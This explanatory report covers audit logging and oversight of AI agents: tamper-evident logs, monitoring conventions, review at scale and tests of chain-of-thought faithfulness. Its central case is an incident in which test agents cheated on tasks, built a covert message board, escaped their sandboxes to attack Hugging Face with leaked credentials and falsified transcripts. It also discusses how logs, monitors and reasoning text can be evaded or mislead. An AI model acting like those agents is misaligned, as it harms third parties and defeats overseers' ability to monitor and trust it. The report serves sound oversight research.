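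These techniques predate AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a system for sealing records of agent runs, traces hash chains to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping. Schneier and Kelsey later adapted the idea to protect logs on machines that an attacker might take over. Certificate Transparency, which publicly logs the certificates that identify websites, uses a related structure called a Merkle tree. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root, and checking one entry requires only a few of the other hashes. According to *Right to History* (2026), earlier research showed that a 3-kilobyte proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

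### What the protection detects

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each layer of protection adds. They generated a log of 10,000 artificial agent events, then edited, deleted or reordered entries at ten positions, including the last two. A plain hash chain detected every reordering, but it missed edits and deletions of the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. Adding a Merkle tree for every 100 entries detected those too.

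Neither method caught a fork, in which an operator keeps two versions of a log, each consistent by itself, and shows them to different people. Bindschaedler and colleagues exposed the forks only by publishing the root of each batch on a public blockchain, where the operator could not later replace it. The perfect scores also depend on the auditor having an untouched copy of the hashes. Detecting that an intruder has cut off the end of a log requires a copy on another machine.

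*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), which describes a design for agents that work across organisations, reports a similar result from a short test of its log. The software detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It did not detect the deletion of the last entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. These tests show that replaying the chain cannot rule out missing entries at the end of a log, although Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can use it to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. This matters after an incident, when the latest entries are often the ones somebody would want to remove.

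Matching hashes and signatures show only that the entries have not changed since the software wrote them. If a faulty email tool reports that it sent a message when it didn't, the software will hash and sign the false report. A falsified transcript would pass the same check. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that entries the software writes after an attacker takes full control of the machine cannot be trusted. Signing an old log cannot show that the log was intact before the signing.

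They also say that completeness is not one of their goals. If an agent's action bypasses the recorder, the chain continues from the previous entry to the next with no visible break. They suggest running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove which program it is running, which would make the recorder harder to bypass, but they have not built this.

### How well existing agents are prepared

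Nian and colleagues drew on a report from Agent Audit, their own scanner, which examines source code without running it. The report covered six open-source projects: OpenHands, Generative Agents, SWE-agent, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct. It listed 617 security findings, and the scanner classed 269 of them as critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it, which could let an attacker run commands or extract data.

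These findings are indirect evidence about records, because the scan did not measure any of the five dimensions directly. Nian and colleagues argue that a project with basic security gaps is unlikely to meet the stricter demands of auditing. That is plausible, but a tool's security does not determine whether it keeps a detailed log. Some of the projects are also research prototypes or benchmarks, whose developers had little reason to build audit trails.

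The figure of 617 is best read as a count of warnings, of which the scanner put 134 in its highest confidence tier. When Nian and colleagues ran a later version of the scanner on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant, it produced 680 raw findings and then automatically classified 615 of them as likely false positives. Most of those reflected permissions that OpenClaw grants to extensions on purpose. The proportion could be quite different in the six projects.

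Their evidence that better records are practical comes from Aegis, a program that sits between an agent's model and its tools. When the model requests a tool call, Aegis extracts the text from the arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the company's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to decide. Each time, it writes a signed, hash-chained log entry that includes the decision.

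Aegis works with 14 software frameworks for building agents. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set that included prompt injections and attempts to extract data. It wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

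The delay is convincingly small. The perfect score on attacks is weaker evidence, because 48 chosen attacks are a poor test of how Aegis would handle an adversary who studies it and adapts. Even if they had been a random sample of real attacks, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of 6%. False alarms could also add up, since an agent making 1,000 harmless calls a day would trigger about 12. Aegis also records the immediate caller but not the full delegation chain, so it would leave open the hardest question in the email case.

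Nian and colleagues developed both tools themselves and acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case. They tested the tools separately and did not run an end-to-end audit.

### What recording costs

Measurements of other systems support the claim that the delay is small. The table adds figures from three of them: *AuditWeave* (2026), a recording library for AI-assisted work; *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds checks on tool calls into an operating system; and *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a security design based on signing. Times are in microseconds (millionths of a second).

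| System | What the developers timed | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Scan, policy check and network round trip for one tool call | 8,300 (median) |
| *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* | All checks for a request with one tool call | about 174 (average) |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | One signature | about 102 |
| *Authenticated Workflows* | One update to a hash chain | under 15 |
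| Agent Flight Recorder | One entry with full protection | 48 (median), against 20 for a plain log |
| *AuditWeave* | One hash-chained entry | about 22 |
| *Governed MCP* | One hash-chained entry | 0.73 |

The table shows that protecting an entry takes a tiny fraction of the time a model needs to respond. It does not rank the systems, because the developers used different machines and timed different things. Relative figures can also mislead. In *AuditWeave*, hash-chained recording took 93 times as long as adding an item to a list in memory, yet one processor core could still record about 44,600 events a second. None of these figures establishes how a recorder would perform with thousands of busy agents, which *Agent Trust Infrastructure* says it did not test.

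The protection also takes little storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues needed 512 bytes per entry, compared with 272 for a plain log, or about half a gigabyte for a million entries. However, their workload was mostly artificial, and a real agent may read long documents whose full text takes far more space than the hashes. The cost of publishing the roots depends on where the operator publishes them. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, they projected a cost of $2.30 on a secondary network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain.

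Computing time is therefore a weak objection to auditing. Privacy is a more serious one, because a log that could reveal the leaked bank details would contain a second copy of them. Nian and colleagues propose recording selectively, redacting and encrypting, but they have not established which of these measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

Bindschaedler and colleagues offer one way to limit the exposure. Their chain contains hashes and basic facts such as the tool's name and the time, while the sensitive content is encrypted and stored elsewhere. Each entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive three keys and read only those entries. This depends on the operator's cooperation, and an auditor who obtains the key for a whole batch can read every entry in it. The company can also erase content by destroying the keys, although whether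 that satisfies the GDPR depends on the circumstances.

### What ordinary monitoring leaves out

Many companies already monitor their software, so one question is whether agents need anything more. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes widely used conventions for the data that programs produce about their own operation. Its conventions for AI define a "span", a record of one operation, for each agent run and each tool call.

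OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define a span, or record, for each run that can include the agent's name, identifier and version, the model, the conversation and the amount of text processed. The conventions have no dedicated field for the person who approved an action, the delegation chain or the integrity of the log. For tool calls, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommend recording the tool's name, but a developer has to switch on recording of the arguments and results. By default, the software should not record instructions, inputs or outputs, because they can be sensitive and large.

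These defaults suit engineers looking for slow or failing components. In the email case, the log would show that the agent called the database, the payment service and the email tool, but omit the file, the address and the text, so action coverage would be high but record fidelity low. Monitoring systems may also keep only a sample of the spans to save space. A sample is enough to estimate average delays, but it may not include the spans needed to investigate one email.

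The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they remained in "Development" status and that each of the last several releases had changed them. One release renamed the field for the AI supplier, so an investigator searching older logs would have to know both names. OpenTelemetry has since moved its *Generative AI semantic conventions* to a separate repository.

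The audit trail that Ojewale and colleagues propose has almost the opposite strengths. It covers the life of a model, from the choice of training data to deployment and monitoring, and logs human decisions as separate events. An entry can record who approved a release, or who waived a safety requirement and why. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage, and investigators use the trail to find out which version was live and who authorised it. But the trail does not cover an agent's individual tool calls or hand-offs. Their software stores hashes of the model's requests and responses, with at most a short preview of the text. Investigators can use a hash to check that a saved email is the original, but they can't recover a lost email from it.

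An investigator of the email disclosure would want records of both the agent's actions and the decisions that put this version of the agent into use. Neither would necessarily show who authorized the agent to act. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) cites research showing that different delegations can leave identical traces. If an agent fetches a customer's file, for example, the database query may look the same whether an employee or another agent asked for it. The paper recommends adding the missing information to existing monitoring formats, which seems more practical than replacing them. Ordinary monitoring could then become sufficient, but companies would first have to agree on the extra fields and protect the resulting records from tampering.

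Structured fields also make the evidence easier to find. Bindschaedler and colleagues looked for the policy check behind a planted failure. A text search of a plain log returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a query on a dedicated field returned only the right one. They wrote both the failures and the queries, so the gap could be smaller in a real investigation with good search tools.

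### Whether blocking matters more

A log cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted database. If a company could use only one safeguard for irreversible actions, blocking the harmful ones would be better than logging them.

In practice, there is rarely a need to choose between blocking and recording, because a program that inspects each call before it runs can record its decision at the same moment, as Aegis does. Even when a system blocks actions, some questions can be answered only from a record. In the email case, the policy check blocked the first draft, and the disclosure happened because an employee approved the second. Nian and colleagues point out that a human override needs a record of where it came from, just as a permitted action needs a trace.

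Some harm also gets past the checks. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* simulated a collusion attack in which a single request reads private data from two offices that should stay separate. Its blocking rules mostly failed to stop the attack, but the log flagged it as a breach of the separation of duties. Although the flag did not prevent the breach, it would have alerted the company and shown it where to look.

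### Rules that depend on meaning

The decidability rate covers only structural rules, which do not include the rule that mattered most in the email case. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, a rule that an agent should not disclose information that could identify the customer. Adding a field to the log would not make this rule decidable, because whether a message breaks it depends on what the text means and what its reader already knows. A message about "the baker who complained in March" contains no name or account number, but it would identify the customer to anyone in a village with one baker.

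A program can check for some warning signs. According to *Authenticated Workflows*, fixed checks, such as a search for personal data in recognisable formats, take 30 to 400 microseconds. Such a check could find a bank account number in the email. It would also need the customer's file to tell whether the number belonged to the recipient or to the second person on the account, and it would still miss the baker.

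A language model can assess the meaning of a message, which takes 150 to 500 milliseconds per check. The log could then record the model's verdict, and a program could verify that every email passed the check before the agent sent it. But that would be a different rule from one that forbids identifying the customer, because the model could wrongly pass an email that does so.

The same difficulty arises under the law, because Article 12's logs have to help identify risks to fundamental rights, and recognising such a risk often requires seeing what the agent wrote and to whom.

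## Can anyone review the records at the scale agents produce them?

People cannot read everything that a large group of agents leaves behind. They rely on samples, alarms and other AI models to decide what to read, and each of these can miss something important. In July 2026, more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents broke the rules of a test, and most of them joined an attack on another company. OpenAI's systems were saving transcripts throughout, but the company took twelve days to work out what its agents were doing.

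### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

On 7 July OpenAI began a large run of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and gave some of them enough budget to work for days. It also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, so it could measure the models' full ability. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

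Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July some of them found that they could leave messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and others soon joined in. By 13 July about 1,200 agents were on the main message board and had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

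Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks. They held back from submitting these answers because they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. They used passwords and keys that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's software, to reach its production systems and copy private data and code.

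Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led staff to stop the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and realised the two companies were probably investigating the same incident.

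In late May, a team at OpenAI had already seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see its significance at the time.

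Faster reading would not have helped on 27 June, because the responders already had the most important fact but lacked a rule that unauthorised communication between agents was serious enough to stop a test. The agents didn't raise the alarm either. When Wijk and colleagues had a model search the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, it found between three and six genuine examples, and none of those agents alerted one.

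### What the investigators had to work with

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices between late July and mid-August. By the end they had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, which is more than most outside investigators could expect.

OpenAI first provided about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched again in more detail and traced six. It later estimated that the set contained roughly 30%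 of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main board, which produced almost 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. The investigators' first test, on a small random sample of messages, had shown that most of the evidence was missing. They repeated it on the combined collection with a second sample and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the agent behind another six, which confirmed that the gap had mostly closed. Both tests required the copy of the board, because it provided an independent list of what the agents had written.

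Most of the transcripts were missing a little activity, partly because resetting an agent's software environment erased its recent history. Wijk and colleagues think they had slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board. Agents had also deliberately falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. METR has since argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical infrastructure.

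The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that reconstructing them was not feasible with the time and computing power available. Without these times, it is hard to tell which agent made a discovery and which copied it. The investigators therefore looked for points where an agent had happened to receive the time, for example in a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the predictions were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The draft logging standard ISO/IEC 24970 recommends timestamps but does not require them. Because they were missing here, the investigators had to spend part of a short visit estimating them, and some of the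 chronology remained uncertain.

### How long the reading would take

A token, the unit of text that a language model processes, is about three quarters of an English word, so a transcript of one million tokens is about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read it. Reading 1,300 such transcripts would take that person 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

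That estimate is low. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, and they were full of code and abbreviations, which take longer to read than ordinary prose at 250 words a minute. If the three investigators had done nothing but read for twelve hours a day, they would have finished about four transcripts in their six days.

The message board was much shorter. It held about 63,000 messages that were not files, which one person could read in 175 hours at ten seconds each. But the investigators found the cryptic messages hard to interpret without knowing what the writer had been doing at the time. Reviewers can discover that agents are cooperating far sooner from a shared channel than from the agents' separate transcripts, but they still need the transcripts to explain what the agents are cooperating on.

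### Using AI models to read

The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. By their last visit, OpenAI allowed them to process 400 million tokens a minute. At that rate, one pass through 1,300 transcripts of a million tokens each would take just over three minutes. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript, far less than paying a person for 50 hours.

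They ran twelve searches across the whole collection, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. In each stretch of text, the model picked out relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the highest-rated examples and some random ones and wrote up their conclusions.

Wijk and colleagues call these AI analysts "often-unreliable" and give examples. One analyst left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of data. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, which were found only on the third visit.

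The investigators found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent in the attack had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst that wrote up the episode did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the action.

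GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, running about 5% of the agents involved. An internal research model ran the rest. The investigators saw no sign that their analysts lied, but they are not confident they would have noticed. A model from another company would have been less likely to share the attackers' tendencies, but it could still have made ordinary mistakes, and OpenAI would have had to give a competitor's system access to confidential transcripts.

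The AI analysts also wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators did not have time to absorb much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches, including the one for attempts to evade security checks. Delegating had reduced 65,000 hours of reading to an amount that three people could almost manage, but it meant they saw mainly what the analysts selected. Wijk and colleagues think that a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the job would have been impossible in six days without AI.

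### The terms of the investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about what the agents did and why. The agreement excluded several other subjects:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked;
- how far the agents had penetrated OpenAI's own systems, which they continued to attack until 19 July;
- how the behaviour had arisen during training;
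- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

The investigators could interview staff and ask for data, but they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the published version to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased others. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

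These terms fell well short of what METR had asked for. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal METR published in late July that would let investigators run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for its origins. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

Critics said the investigation was not independent. OpenAI chose the period, could edit the result and could decline to invite the same people back. They argued that no other industry would call such an arrangement independent, and some pointed to the much stronger powers of the US agency that investigates air accidents. Members of Congress had similar complaints. TechSpot reports that Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about the restrictions on the investigators. Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an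 inquiry in September, objected that OpenAI had "redacted many important details" from its own report, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Office of Rep. Casar complained in a letter that the company had not released the logs he had requested.

Wijk and colleagues say they accepted because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. They also saw value in getting researchers in early, while OpenAI was still investigating. METR took no payment apart from the credits.

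The critics are right about the terms, but on the questions the investigators were allowed to ask, their report is hard to dismiss as a company document. The investigators challenged the completeness of OpenAI's first data, obtained much more, and published unflattering findings along with the weaknesses of their own methods. The exclusions did more damage than the redactions because they left OpenAI as the only source on why its safeguards failed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's own report also omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents, which is normally the first entry in a transcript.

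### Would an alarm have stopped it?

OpenAI already used AI models to monitor the chains of thought of its internal coding agents, but had focused this monitoring less on research work such as these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board, and a monitor that reads chains of thought should catch that easily. But OpenAI was testing the system on an incident it had already studied closely, and did not say how many false alarms the same settings would produce. The claim also depends on agents writing down what they are doing, which they may not always do.

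Someone would also have had to act on the page, so OpenAI has changed its escalation rules. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI expects the people paged to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers. Under these rules, the responders on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue. However, the rules will be burdensome to follow if most alerts are false.

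### Why most alerts may be false

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, ten of which involve serious misconduct. A monitor detects 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 0.1% of the good ones.

| | Runs | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct | 10 | 9 |
| No misconduct | 999,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | about 1,009 |

Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts are real. If staff spent half an hour on each alert, they would need about 500 hours to find the nine bad runs, and they would still miss the tenth. After a few hundred false alarms, they might also start dismissing alerts too quickly.

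Cutting false alarms would help much more than raising the detection rate to 100%, which would add only one real alert. At a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the monitor would raise about 109 alerts, of which 9 would be real. Alternatively, a second, equally accurate monitor could check the runs flagged by the original, which would in theory leave about eight real alerts and one false one. This assumes the two monitors make unrelated mistakes. Two copies of the same model would probably make mistakes on the same runs, so the real improvement could be much smaller.

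The July incident was an easier case. OpenAI has not published the exact number of agents in the test, but suppose it was 30,000. The 1,200 agents on the message board would then be 4% of them. The same monitor would flag 1,080 of the 1,200 and only about 29 others, so 97% of its alerts would be real. Misconduct that spreads among agents produces a hard-to-miss cluster of alerts, whereas a single agent quietly copying a customer database would produce one alert among a thousand.

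### Choosing which runs to read

Companies can also check runs at random, as auditors do with invoices. Random checks work well for common problems. In the example with 30,000 agents, a sample of 100 transcripts would have a 98% chance of including at least one agent from the message board. That chance would have been much lower on the first evening, when only a few dozen agents had joined. A reviewer would also have to read far enough to reach the relevant part, and reading all 100 transcripts in full would take 5,000 hours.

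Random checks are a poor way to find rare misconduct. If ten runs in a million involve misconduct, a reviewer who reads 10,000 runs at random has about a 10% chance of seeing any of the ten. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would need to read about 260,000.

Choosing runs by risk is more efficient, and OpenAI's findings suggest how a company might do it. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. Reviewers could have known both facts about a run before it began, so they could have focused on agents with large reasoning budgets working on unsolved tasks. They would still need to check some runs at random, because selection rules based on one incident may miss other kinds of problems.

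### Finding the step that went wrong

Once a reviewer knows that a run failed, they need to find out where, a task researchers call failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used test of whether models can do this. Its dataset, Who&When, contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, people labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

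The best automated method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Some methods did worse than guessing. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can do.

*AgentRx* (2026), from researchers at Microsoft, uses sources such as tool descriptions to derive rules that a correct run should satisfy. It checks each step against those rules and lists the violations with the evidence for each. A language model then uses the list to choose the critical step and the type of failure. On 115 failed runs labelled by hand, this worked better than earlier methods. The list also lets a human reviewer check the verdict without rereading the whole run, which may be as useful as the gain in accuracy.

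In the more recent Hugging Face investigation, the AI analysts found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, in a far larger body of text than either benchmark contains. But they were looking for who wrote a known message, and they could search for its wording. Finding a cause requires judging what would have happened if one step had been different, with no such text to search for.

People may also disagree about the right answer. In the email case, Who&When's definition would probably select the agent's request for data because it came first, but a court might care more about the employee's approval. Even a perfect score on such a benchmark would not settle who should answer for the harm.

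### When people approve almost everything

People also review agents' actions one at a time, when an agent stops to ask for permission. This avoids having to read millions of words afterwards, but it works only if the person pays attention. After many similar requests, people tend to click "approve" without much thought, which is called approval fatigue.

*Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93% of the permission requests they see. The high rate could be due to fatigue, but careful users would also approve 93% of the requests if that share were harmless.

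Medicine has longer experience with automated warnings. Prescribing software warns doctors about dangerous doses and combinations of drugs. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the overrides were reasonable because the warnings didn't apply to the patient. But doctors who get used to dismissing irrelevant warnings may also dismiss an important one.

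The pace of requests makes careful review harder. If 16 agents each ask for permission once every ten minutes, their supervisor receives 96 requests an hour, or about one every 37 seconds. That may be long enough to read a short email, but not to open the customer's file and check whose bank details the email contains.

Many users respond by no longer approving each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching for trouble, which may be a better use of their attention as long as the actions can be undone. Watching for trouble would not have helped with the email, because nobody could unsend it.

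Another option is to let a model handle routine requests and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. OpenAI offers such a reviewer for its coding agent. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the July incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This can leave a person with few enough requests to study each one, but the model decides which requests the person sees.

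A company could measure whether its staff really review agents' requests by mixing in a few harmful ones, made safe in advance, and counting how many the staff approve. Airports test baggage screeners similarly by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures. An approval log alone would not show this, because an employee who reads every request and one who reads none can leave identical entries.

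## Does the written reasoning reflect what the model computed?

The written reasoning partly reflects what the model computed, but nobody can yet tell from a single transcript which parts to believe. Researchers can measure over many runs how often a model's reasoning leaves out something that changed its answer, and the results vary widely between models and tasks. The investigators of the July attack relied on the agents' chains of thought to work out why the agents acted as they did. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, writes reasoning that reveals less.

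### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the computation that produced the answer or action. Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another AI model, can predict or detect a model's behaviour from its chain of thought or actions, so it also depends on how capable the monitor is and what it is meant to detect.

In the email case, suppose a planted instruction in the customer's file caused the agent to include the second person's bank details, and the agent's reasoning said instead that the customer had asked for them. The reasoning would be unfaithful, but a monitor looking for disclosures could still catch the email because the reasoning mentions the bank details. Suppose another agent, reviewing software, accurately sets out its analysis in twenty pages of technical argument that contain a mistake. Its reasoning would be faithful,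 but a monitor that couldn't follow the argument would miss the mistake.

In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-14B, a model anyone can download, look for security flaws in code. Altering the model's internal state gave some evidence that its stated reasoning affected its verdicts. But a jury of three OpenAI models graded only 42% of the analyses correctly, even when given the reference answer. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have been correct 53% of the time.

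In their other experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint from a supposed authority, but seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor succeeded even though no one had verified that the reasoning was faithful. It may not have needed the reasoning, since a rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

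### How reasoning text can mislead

A language model writes one token at a time, running its network once for each. If a question is easy enough, the model can compute an answer before it writes any reasoning. The reasoning then justifies an answer the model already has, which researchers call post-hoc rationalisation. For example, a bank's AI agent might reject a loan applicant because of their postcode, then cite their income as the reason.

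Written reasoning can also help a model compute an answer without describing the computation. Each extra token gives the model another pass, and later passes can use the results of earlier ones. In principle, a model could use many passes to process a patient's age while writing about something else, and a reader might wrongly assume that the text described the steps the model took.

A model could also hide content in its wording, a practice called steganography. For example, the choice between "but" and "however" could carry a signal that the model uses later and a human reader takes for style. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) lists all of these as documented failures. A test that detects one may miss the others, so researchers use several tests.

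### Planting a hint

The oldest of the common tests gives the model a reason to change its answer and checks whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. The tester asks a multiple-choice question and records the answer.
2. The tester asks again, adding a hint that favours a different option, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B".
3. The tester keeps only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
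4. The faithfulness rate is the share of those answers in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

If a model changes its answer after seeing a hint on 40 of 200 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of those 40, its acknowledgment rate is 25%. Researchers found that same rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025, and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, though both models are long out of date.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A company that logs only what its agent tells the user would therefore miss most of the acknowledgements.

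The rates depend on the classification method. In earlier work, Young classified the same 10,276 influenced answers by three methods and got rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The test also becomes less informative as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint produces no influenced answers to classify.

### Editing and rewording the reasoning

Testers can also change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. To test for rationalisation, they can cut the reasoning off partway and make the model answer immediately. If the answer after a tenth of the reasoning is always the same as the final answer, the model probably did not need the rest.

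The tester can also insert a mistake. Suppose the loan agent writes that an applicant has €400 left over each month. The tester changes this to €40 and lets the agent continue. If the agent still approves the loan, the decision probably did not depend on that figure, although the agent might have noticed the error and corrected it without writing the correction down. Young reports that in earlier experiments of this kind on Claude models, the written reasoning influenced the answer much more on some tasks than on others. A good result on mathematics is therefore weak evidence about loan decisions.

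The natural test for hidden content is to have another model paraphrase the reasoning, then have the original model answer from the paraphrase. Suppose the original model gets 50% of questions right with no reasoning, 80% with its own text and 79% with the paraphrase. Nearly all the benefit then comes from the meaning. If the paraphrase brought it to only 55%, 25 of the 30 points would depend on the original wording. This could be a sign of hidden content, but a careless paraphrase that dropped a necessary number could have the same effect.

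A rationalisation would easily pass the paraphrase test, because a false justification is still false when reworded. The cutting and inserting tests can show that the written reasoning affected the answer, but not that it mentions every other influence on the answer.

### Predicting the answer to an altered question

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from what an explanation is for. If a model says it diagnosed heart disease because of the patient's age, a reader should be better able to predict its diagnosis for a younger patient. Their test works as follows:

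1. A model answers a question about, say, a patient's record and explains its answer.
2. The testers find a real record in the same dataset that differs in one or two features.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the original answer but not the explanation, and guesses how the first model will answer for the new record.
4. The predictor guesses again with the explanation.
5. The first model answers for the new record, and the testers check both guesses.

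The result is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without explanations and A₁ its accuracy with them, then

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

Suppose the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them. It has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the NSG is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Perfect explanations would score 100% and useless ones 0%. A negative score means the explanations made the predictions worse.

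Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. On average across five predictors, every model's explanations helped, with NSGs from 11.0% to 36.5%. The main experiment used explanations written for users, but the conclusion held when the predictors read the models' reasoning instead.

Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models lack by replacing them with explanations from other models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in every family, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the NSG was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's, so a model with no access to the original computation provided roughly nine tenths of the benefit. These explanations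 seem to be useful largely because they are sensible accounts of the problem.

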